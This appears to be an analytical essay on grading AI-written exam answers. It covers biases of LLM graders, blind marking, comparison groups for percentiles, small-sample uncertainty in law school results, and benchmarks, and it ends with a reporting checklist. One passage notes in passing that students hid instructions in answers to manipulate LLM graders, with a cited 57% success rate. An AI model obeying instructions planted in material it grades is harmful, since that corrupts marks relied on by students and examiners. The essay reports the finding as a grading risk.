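The two graders disagree about X's lead by six marks. Either X or Y favours its own answers, or both do, and human marks for the same answers would help to show which. A difference in general severity between the graders cancels out of this comparison, but so does any preference they share. If both overrate the typical prose of LLMs, their marks could agree perfectly and still put the AI too far ahead of the students. Lin's experiment has the same limitation, since all the written answers it compared came from LLMs.

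An LLM grader can also miss a mistake that it would make itself. Nagl cites research in which LLMs grading without a reference answer agreed with experts only on questions that the LLMs could answer themselves. The Durham physics answers, all written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, include some examples. On 13 of the 1,151 school and textbook questions, all five LLM graders gave full marks to an answer that the human graders had given zero. One question asked for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. GPT-3.5 gave the weight of the water and left out the air pressing down on it, so its answer was about a seventh of the correct one. When the graders had the official solutions, the number of such cases fell from 13 to 2.

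An error this rare would hardly affect an average, but graders can make more serious errors on longer work. Nagl describes a Polish study of the exam for members of a public procurement appeals board. An LLM grader, given the examining committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, scored three AI-written judgments 85 to 90 out of 100. The committee had given them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors.

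LLM graders can also be biased against AI work. On the Durham essays, human graders gave AI and student work almost the same average mark, while the LLM graders generally gave the AI's essays lower marks. Without example scripts or guidance, their combined grades were 5.4 marks less accurate on the AI's essays than on the students'. Researchers therefore can't assume that machine grading favours AI and subtract a standard amount from its marks.

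A machine can pass every test on student scripts and still distort the comparison. Suppose that an exam consists of short answers that are either right or wrong, and that the grader accepts every correct answer. It catches nine in ten of the students' mistakes, which are varied and often obvious, but only half of the AI's, which are fluent and sometimes match its own:

| | Students | AI | AI's lead |
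|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 70% | 80% | 10 points |
| Wrong answers that the machine accepts | 3% | 10% | |
| Machine's mark | 73% | 90% | 17 points |

The machine marks about 97% of the answers on the students' scripts correctly. If the AI's scripts made up 5% of the validation sample, including them would barely change that figure. Researchers therefore need to compare human and machine marks on the AI's scripts separately, using enough scripts for a useful comparison. If the differences between human and machine marks have a standard deviation of 7 marks, the estimated difference in the machine's bias between 50 AI scripts and 50 student scripts has a standard error of 7 × √(1/50 + 1/50), or 1.4 marks. With 16 AI scripts and the same 50 student scripts, the standard error is 2.0 marks.

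Evaluators can also include scripts whose quality they already know. Lin included blank answers, which got zero every time, and official answers, which got at least 90% of the marks in 285 of 288 gradings. A harder test would be a fluent AI answer to which an expert has added a serious mistake.

### Sole grader, second grader or check

A machine can grade most scripts alone when the questions have checkable answers, the machine has the official solutions, and people mark a random sample of both AI and student scripts. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), a randomised experiment on workplace-style tasks, took a similar approach. An AI graded all the responses, and people graded 117 of them, about 10%, drawn from every experimental group. The correlation between the AI's grades and people's grades was 0.95.

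Researchers can use the human marks to correct the machine's averages, separately for AI and student scripts:

corrected average = machine's average for all scripts + average of (human mark − machine mark) in the sample

Suppose a machine grader gives the AI's scripts an average of 70 and the students' scripts an average of 62. People also grade a sample of these scripts, and on average they give the AI's scripts five marks fewer than the machine did and the students' scripts one mark fewer. Correcting for these differences lowers the averages to 65 and 61, which reduces the AI's lead from eight marks to four.

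This saves a lot of human marking only if the machine is fairly accurate. The standard error of the correction depends on how much the differences between human and machine marks vary. In Corsi and colleagues' results, these differences had a standard deviation of about 6.9 marks at Cambridge, 6.3 at Nottingham and 10.1 at Manchester Metropolitan, while the staff marks themselves had standard deviations of 9.0, 7.0 and 11.2. Even an unlimited supply of machine-marked assignments would improve precision only as much as having people mark about 70% more assignments at Cambridge and less than 25% more at the other two. For essays like these, researchers may as well have people mark as many scripts as they can afford.

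Universities face further limits when marks count towards students' results. The Durham team notes that England's exam regulator, Ofqual, does not allow AI to be the only marker in the exams it oversees. According to Nagl, the EU's AI Act classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, with duties for their providers and users from December 2027, but exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research. Students can also try to manipulate an LLM grader by hiding instructions in their answers, which worked 57% of the time in tests of rubric-based graders that Nagl cites.

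A machine used as a second grader marks every script independently of a human grader, and neither should see the other's mark. The best support for this use comes from the results on GCSE-style answers, where the leading LLMs agreed with each examiner at least as well as another examiner did. Averaging the two graders' marks halves the machine's bias but doesn't remove it. If the machine overrated AI scripts by six marks relative to students' scripts, the average would still add three marks to the AI's lead. Reporting the lead separately for each grader is safer. A second LLM isn't a good substitute for the human, because the errors of the three LLMs on the psychology assignments were strongly related.

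The most cautious way to use a machine grader is to check human marks. The human mark stands unless the machine's is very different, in which case a person rereads the script. Posner suggests this for law exams. In ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence can be used for grading law school exams*, Schwarcz says professors should grade by themselves and then use AI to look for discrepancies, while Jack Graves of Syracuse University lets the AI grade first and spot-checks its work. Schwarcz's order is better for research, because graders who see a proposed mark may stay close to it, as the Greek teachers seem to have done.

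Disagreement between several LLMs can also show which scripts need a human reader, but only for some kinds of work. On the school and textbook physics questions, the 20% of answers on which the five models disagreed most accounted for 59% of the total error in the models' combined marks. On the essays, choosing scripts this way was worse than choosing them at random.

A check can introduce bias if it flags more of the AI's scripts than the students'. If the machine undermarks AI essays, as at Durham, and reviewers look again only at scripts where the human mark is much higher than the machine's, most of those scripts will be the AI's. Any reviewer who compromises between the two marks will then lower the AI's average. Reviewers should therefore re-mark flagged scripts without seeing either mark, along with some unflagged scripts from both the AI and the students.

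## From marks to a claim about how well AI performs

A mark of 66 or a grade of B− means little to anyone who doesn't know the course, so researchers usually summarize their results with a claim such as "the AI performs like an A student". Whether that claim is true depends on fair grading, but also on which people the researchers compare the AI with, how many exams it took and how closely those exams resemble others. Law schools provide the clearest examples, because US law professors have been giving their final exams to OpenAI's models since ChatGPT's first weeks.

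### A C+ student at the bottom of the class

*ChatGPT Goes to Law School* (Choi, Hickman and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in which one professor at the University of Minnesota had ChatGPT answer four final exams in December 2022 and formatted the answers to look like students' scripts. Three colleagues then graded the scripts blind, mixed in with the students', except in Taxation, which was all multiple choice and required no judgement from a grader. The professors removed ChatGPT's scripts and recalculated the curve before settling the students' grades.

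| Course | ChatGPT's grade | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Law | B | 36th of 40 |
| Employee Benefits | B− | 18th of 19 |
| Taxation | C− | 66th of 67 |
| Torts | C− | 75th of 75 |

Choi and colleagues summarise this as the performance of a C+ student. If a B is worth 3.0 grade points, a B− 2.67 and a C− 1.67, the average is 2.25, which is closest to a C+ (2.33). But ChatGPT outscored only about 3% of the students on the four courses, while most readers will picture a C+ student as somewhat below the middle of the class. Minnesota curves each course to an average of about B+ and rarely gives a D or an F, so a C− is close to the lowest grade anyone gets.

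The same four grades also support other claims. ChatGPT passed every course, and a student who kept up that record could graduate, but the school would put that student on academic probation, as it does with anyone whose average is 2.6 or lower. The other students were also strong, since Minnesota ranked 21st among US law schools and 99% of its 2022 graduates passed the bar exam at the first attempt. Work that placed at the bottom of this class might therefore place in the middle at another school.

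An average also hides how unevenly ChatGPT performed. ChatGPT beat the class average on a technical question about employee benefits but scored near zero on some other questions. On one constitutional law question, it clearly identified only one of the five legal issues. Suppose two candidates both average 60 on exams with a pass mark of 40, and their marks are normally distributed. A candidate whose marks have a standard deviation of 5 will almost never fail, while one whose marks have a standard deviation of 20 will fail about 16% of the time. "Performs like a C+ student" is therefore a poor prediction of how the model will do on its next exam if its marks vary much more than a C+ student's do.

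### Percentiles and the bar exam

A percentile is the share of a comparison group that scores lower. It depends on who is in that group as much as a letter grade does, although it looks more precise. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had scored around the top 10% on a simulated Uniform Bar Examination, which many US states use to license lawyers. *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) describes the test, which included essays as well as multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 scored 298 (158 for multiple choice and 140 for written answers), compared with a usual pass mark of 270.

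The examiners don't publish percentiles, so Martínez, in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, went looking for the source of the top-10% figure. It matches a chart from the bar exam that Illinois held in February, when most candidates are people who failed the previous July. Against other groups, GPT-4 did less well:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
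| February candidates | 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's answers are the same in every row. Martínez estimated the last two rows by assuming that scores follow a normal distribution. The overall percentile in the last row can be checked against the one above it:

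percentile among those who passed = (share scoring below GPT-4 − share failing) / share passing

On Martínez's assumptions, about 30% of first-time candidates score under 270, so the percentile among the other 70% is (62 − 30) / 70, or about 46. This is closer to the 45th percentile in the paper's results than to the 48th in its abstract.

The right comparison group depends on the claim. The claim that GPT-4 passed needs no comparison group. For "better than most people who try to become lawyers", first-time candidates are a sensible group, since including people who are retaking the exam counts its weakest candidates more than once. For "better than most new lawyers", the group should include only those who passed, and the claim is false when GPT-4 is compared with them. Even their scores may understate what lawyers can do, because candidates have little reason to aim for more than a pass.

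The written answers also raise a grading problem. Katz and colleagues graded GPT-4's essays themselves by comparing them with good answers that Maryland had published. They knew whose essays they were grading and reported no rubric. Official graders get detailed guidelines for each question and first mark 30 practice essays blind to align their standards. Katz and colleagues later gave blinded samples to independent lawyers, whose marks were as high or higher, but those lawyers apparently had no rubric either. Martínez calculates that if the essay score were nine points too high, GPT-4 would fall from the 42nd percentile to the 24th among first-time candidates. The pass itself is much less in doubt, because GPT-4 scored 28 points above the passing mark.

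A comparison group can also change from year to year. TaxProf Blog's *July MBE Scores Fall* reports that the average on the multiple-choice half of the bar exam dropped from 142.4 in July 2025 to 140.7 in July 2026. Martínez's figures imply a standard deviation of about 18 points, so a model that scored 142.4 both times would have risen from about the 50th percentile to the 54th.

### Maryland's grades and what the graders knew

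Professors at the University of Maryland's law school have tested three OpenAI models on their own exams. In late 2023, GPT-4-turbo's grades ranged from B+ to D. In spring 2025, the reasoning model o3 took eight exams, and TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* reports that it received three A+s, an A, an A−, two B+s and a B. *Artificial Intelligence Becomes a Star Law Student, Study Reveals* (Mohandass, 2025) reports that the A+s were in Constitutional Law, Professional Responsibility and Property. The professors tested GPT-5.5 in spring 2026.

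The 2025 grading was evidently not blind. In their conclusion, the professors proposed that next time the registrar paste the AI's answers into the usual exam software, "so that we can grade it truly blindly". They also planned to tell the model to make occasional spelling mistakes, as students do under time pressure, and to test whether they could pick out its scripts. Their summary of the 2026 study describes it as a repeat of the experiment but doesn't mention the registrar, spelling mistakes or blinding, so it is unclear whether they carried out the plan.

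If the professors knew in both years which scripts were the AI's, a bias for or against AI could have affected both sets of grades. If they graded blind only in 2026, part of any change since 2025 could be due to the blinding. In the experiment with labelled advice, an AI label lowered ratings by 0.26 standard deviations. If grades in a class have a standard deviation of 0.4 grade points, an effect of that size would lower the AI's grade by about 0.1 points, which is almost as large as the change in the average grade between the two years.

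### Has AI stopped improving at law exams?

The Maryland professors concluded that GPT-5.5 had not noticeably outperformed o3 and had arguably done worse, and they suggested that progress might have plateaued. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* lists GPT-5.5's grades as two A+s, three As, two As and a B+. The list gives As twice, so the two listed separately were probably A−s that lost their minus signs.

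Converting the grades to points, with an A+ worth 4.33, an A 4.0, an A− 3.67 and so on, gives these averages:

- o3: (3 × 4.33 + 4.00 + 3.67 + 2 × 3.33 + 3.00) / 8 = 3.79
- GPT-5.5: (2 × 4.33 + 3 × 4.00 + 2 × 3.67 + 3.33) / 8 = 3.92

GPT-5.5 is therefore ahead by about 0.13 points, or by 0.21 if the doubtful grades really were As. To see how much of this could be luck, researchers can compare the difference with its standard error:

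standard error = √(SD² of o3's grades / 8 + SD² of GPT-5.5's grades / 8)

The standard deviations are 0.53 and 0.35, so the standard error of the difference is 0.22, nearly twice the difference itself. The 95% range for the true change runs from a loss of 0.36 points to a gain of 0.61. One step on the scale, such as from B+ to A−, is 0.33 points, so the grades are consistent with GPT-5.5 being a full step worse than o3, nearly two steps better or anything in between. The professors acknowledge that noise in a small sample could explain the result, and it easily could. With grades this variable, they would have needed about 29 exams for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of one step.

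The case that performance declined from o3 to GPT-5.5 depends on what the professors count. GPT-5.5 got fewer A+s than o3, but its worst grade was better. The professors also offer explanations for o3's two lowest grades. In Secured Transactions, they had failed to give it a key part of the exam instructions. In Administrative Law, its training data ended before the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a central case. Without those two exams, o3's average rises to 4.00, slightly above GPT-5.5's. However, this removes bad grades from only one model. A fair comparison would apply the same exclusion rule to both models, chosen before anyone saw the grades. Even with the one-sided exclusion, the gap between the averages is less than half a standard error.

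The grading scale also limits the possible findings. o3 already had an A+, the highest grade, on three of the eight exams and was one step below it on a fourth. A+s on all eight would have raised its average by only 0.54 points. A model could write far better answers than the best student in the class and still get the same A+, so these grades can't show whether AI has become superhuman at law exams. The professors call GPT-5.5's results "far short of superhuman", which is fair for the exam where it got a B+ but not for the two where it got an A+.

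They mention other legal benchmarks on which scores seem to have levelled off, but a benchmark can have a ceiling too. GPT-5.5 scored 91.7% on one from the legal AI company Harvey, with perfect scores on 43% of the tasks (Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey on GPT 5.5, Clio vs the Status Quo, Legal Innovators +* (2026)), so later models can improve on its score by at most 8.3 percentage points.

The curve corrects for a professor's general strictness but not for any extra strictness towards AI text. If different professors took part in 2026, a difference in their attitudes to AI may therefore also have affected the comparison between o3 and GPT-5.5. Comparing the two models course by course, with the same professor each time, would remove some of this variation. Better still, each professor could grade new answers by both models to the same exam, blind and in the same week.

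The earlier improvement, from GPT-4-turbo to o3, is much easier to defend because it is too large to be plausibly explained by luck. GPT-4-turbo's grades ranged from D to B+, while o3's ranged from B to A+, with a B+ or higher on seven of eight exams.

### Few exams and one answer to each

The same calculation gives a range for each model's average grade, assuming the exams are a random sample of those the model might have taken.

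| Model | Exams | Average grade points | 95% range | In letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT at Minnesota | 4 | 2.25 | 1.2–3.3 | About D+ to B+ |
| o3 at Maryland | 8 | 3.79 | 3.3–4.2 | B+ to nearly A+ |
| GPT-5.5 at Maryland | 8 | 3.92 | 3.6–4.2 | A− to nearly A+ |

"o3 performs like an A student" is a reasonable summary of a range whose middle is between an A− and an A. ChatGPT's rank near the bottom of all four classes is a finding, but "ChatGPT is a C+ student" is hardly a finding about grades.

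These ranges reflect both differences between exams and chance variation in the model's answers. An LLM can answer the same question differently each time, and a researcher who submits one answer per exam can't tell how much this affects the marks. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models each of 60 graduate economics problems five times, using the setting that should make answers as repeatable as possible. The final answer still changed from one run to the next about one time in six. Essays can vary in many more ways than final answers, though some of the variation won't affect the mark.

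More answers per exam reduce this kind of luck, but more exams reduce both kinds:

standard error = √(exam variance / exams + answer variance / (exams × answers per exam))

Suppose a model's true level varies between exams with a standard deviation of 0.4 grade points, and repeated answers to the same exam vary with a standard deviation of 0.3. Eight exams with one answer each give a standard error of 0.18. If professors can grade 24 AI scripts, three answers to each of the eight exams reduce the standard error to 0.15, while one answer to each of 24 exams reduces it to 0.10.

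Researchers can also choose among prompts, and this choice affects the result more than rerunning one prompt does. Martínez repeated Katz and colleagues' multiple-choice test and got 75.6% accuracy, compared with their 75.7%. A bare request to answer the question lowered accuracy to 70.9%, and a prompt with worked examples raised it to 79.5%. Among first-time candidates, those two scores fall at the 64th and 87th percentiles. At Minnesota, Choi and colleagues tried three kinds of prompt on 95 multiple-choice questions, which produced 51, 47 and 44 correct answers, and used the prompt that scored highest. The differences could have been due to chance. If they were, choosing the prompt after seeing the scores slightly inflates the reported result.

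### Which other exams a result applies to

A student who gets an A in Torts will probably do well in Contracts, because both depend on the same reading, reasoning and hard work. Teachers know this from generations of students, but they don't have that experience with LLMs. Barros, Moore and Barros-King found that GPT-4 did relatively well on bar exam questions and very badly on some law school exams. Alongside GPT-4's bar exam result, OpenAI reported scores at about the 54th percentile on the writing section of the GRE, a graduate admissions test, and no higher than the 44th on two English exams for school students.

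Some of these differences have identifiable causes. ChatGPT did worst at Minnesota when an essay called for specific cases or theories from the course. In Constitutional Law it discussed due process and the seizure of property, prominent topics in the subject that this course hadn't covered. It also got only 8 of 29 tax questions involving mathematics right, about what guessing would achieve, compared with 16 of 31 other tax questions. Newer models calculate far better, so that weakness no longer applies, but they still lack what a professor said in class unless someone provides it. Providing it may not help, either. When the Maryland professors gave o3 one colleague's 70,000 words of class notes, it did slightly worse, though this was a single exam.

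An exam's time limit affects what a grade shows, as does its subject. Sag explains in *AI, Accommodations, and Assessment Integrity* that law professors put more issues in their exams than anyone can address in the time, because this spreads out the grades. A student's A on such an exam is therefore partly a reward for speed. An LLM can write thousands of words in a few minutes, so the time limit barely constrains it. If the students had a week for the same questions, they would find more of the issues and the AI's rank would probably fall. An A on a timed exam is therefore weaker evidence about legal work with a distant deadline when an AI earns it than when a student does.

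### Students with AI and models that have seen the questions

Students who use AI raise the standard that the AI has to beat. Suppose unaided students average 70 with a standard deviation of 10 and an AI scores 85, which puts it at the 93rd percentile. If 30% of the class hands in AI answers of the same typical quality, about half of those will score higher than the AI's, and its percentile will drop to 0.7 × 93 + 0.3 × 50, or about 80, even though its answers are the same.

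A supervised exam for the same class can reveal the problem. Morales (2026), in *Professor suspected AI-powered cheating on take-home midterms, makes finals in-person*, reports that only two students scored within 10% of their midterm mark when the final moved into the classroom. The comparison is imperfect because a final covers more material and may be harder, and some students do badly in an exam room. But marks from a supervised and an unsupervised exam still show how much the choice of comparison group could matter, which researchers with only take-home marks have to guess.

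The model may also have seen the questions during training, which is why ETH's staff wrote new ones. The bar exam is closed-book for humans, but Martínez notes that it is effectively open-book for GPT-4, which was trained on so much legal text. This gives the model an advantage even if the exact questions are new.

Akimitsu didn't publish the 60 economics problems or their solutions, to keep them out of training data. Akimitsu also added an irrelevant passage to each problem, without changing the answer, to test how easily the models could be distracted. Accuracy fell by 12.3 percentage points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse, even though the models rated the altered problems as easier.

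This shows that a high score on clean questions may fall after a small change in wording. It is weaker evidence that the models had been relying on memory, since an irrelevant passage can also mislead someone reasoning from scratch. Students would probably lose marks too. To learn whether AI is more easily distracted than students are, a researcher would have to give both versions of the questions to a class.

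### Exams with an answer key

Benchmarks named after exams or drawn from them can test a model on thousands of questions, since no professor has to read the answers. *Humanity's Last Exam*, which Phan and colleagues published in January 2025, contains difficult questions from many disciplines and checks each reply against a known answer. The best model in their paper scored 8%. Anthropic (November 2026), in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reports 74.2% for Fable 5.2 with tools. Artificial Analysis (October 2026), in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*, reports 68% for the slightly older Claude Opus 5.5 on a refined set of 1,000 questions. The six-point gap between these last two scores doesn't measure progress, because the questions differ as well as the models.

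The rise from 8% to 74% in less than two years is far larger than any error in the scoring. But the 74% can't be converted to a grade such as a C or an upper second, because no class has ever taken this exam and its authors chose the questions to defeat the models of the time. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, reports that the best model solved six or seven of ten research-level mathematics problems. A teacher might give a C− for that share of a classroom test, but hardly any student could solve even one of these problems, so the model would have earned an A+ if graded on a curve.

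Other benchmarks are closer to real university exams. A team at ETH Zurich built LEXam from 340 law exams on 116 courses, in English and German. It has 2,841 questions that need long written answers and 2,045 multiple-choice questions, according to The Faculty Lounge's *Another Paper on AI and Law School Performance* (2025). Using 340 exams instead of eight reduces the random error from the choice of exams by a factor of about six and a half. However, an LLM has to grade the long answers, which raises the usual doubts about machine grading of AI-written work, and there are no marks from a class of students to compare the scores with.

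Akimitsu's economics problems fall between the two kinds. Each has a single correct answer and a worked solution, and the LLM Grok 4.3 checked the responses against them. A second LLM regraded 2,750 responses and agreed with Grok 4.3 on 97.6%. The average model solved 59% of the clean problems, and the best model solved 83%.

Large numbers of responses can make such results look more certain than they are. Akimitsu scored 45,402 responses. If all of them were independent, the estimated effect of the irrelevant passages would have a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points, but the actual standard error is 2.7 points because the responses came from only 60 problems and 38 models. For the same reason, the best model's 83% could easily be several points higher or lower on another 60 problems of the same kind.

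| | Blind-graded scripts | Benchmark with a key or machine grader |
|---|---|---|
| Typical size | Four to eight exams | Dozens to thousands of questions |
| What the score means | Rank among people who took the same exam | Share of questions right |
| Main source of error | Graders, and few exams | Questions seen in training, and a missing human comparison |
| Quality of an argument | Graders can judge it | A key can't, and a machine grader may misjudge it |
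| Time to test a new model | A semester | Hours or days |

The last row gives the reason that the newest models have many benchmark scores but few blind-graded exams. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon all appeared in November 2026, and there appears to be no published study in which blind graders marked their answers to a university exam. Existing blind studies used ChatGPT at Minnesota, GPT-4 at Reading, and GPT-4o and o1-preview at ETH. GPT-5.5 is the newest model with a set of law school grades, but the grading may not have been blind. In the contract law comparison by Salinas and colleagues, professors judged Gemini 2.5 Pro without seeing who had written each answer, but the answers were short replies to students' questions.

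The claim that current models perform like A students is therefore an inference from older models' grades and newer models' benchmark scores. The inference is reasonable for many courses, because o3 already averaged between an A− and an A, and the newest models are much stronger. For any particular course it is still a guess, since o3 got a B in Administrative Law despite that average.

### A reporting checklist

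Readers can judge such a claim for themselves if researchers publish the following:

| What to report | Error this prevents |
|---|---|
| Model version, settings, full prompts and any tools | Crediting a better model with gains that came from a better prompt |
| Number of attempts at each question and the rule for choosing one | Presenting the best of several answers as typical |
| What graders knew about the source, and their guesses afterwards | Mistaking a bias for or against AI for a difference in quality |
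| Who graded which scripts, with each grader's marks before discussion | Mistaking a lenient grader for a good script |
| Who is in the comparison group and how they took the exam | Claiming the 90th percentile against people who mostly failed last time |
| The curve, and the AI's rank as well as its grade | Reading "C+" as slightly below average when the AI came nearly last |
| Whether students could have used AI | Taking a partly AI-written set of scripts as the human standard |
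| When the questions were written and when the model's training data ends | Mistaking memory for reasoning, or a missed court ruling for poor reasoning |
| Number of exams and a 95% range for the average | Announcing a plateau when a large gain is still possible |
| How many results are already at the top of the scale | Taking a ceiling for an end to progress |
| Marks for each course and question | Assuming that an A in one subject means an A in the next |
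| Who or what scored the answers, and a human check of AI scripts | Treating a machine's preference for fluent text as a higher mark |
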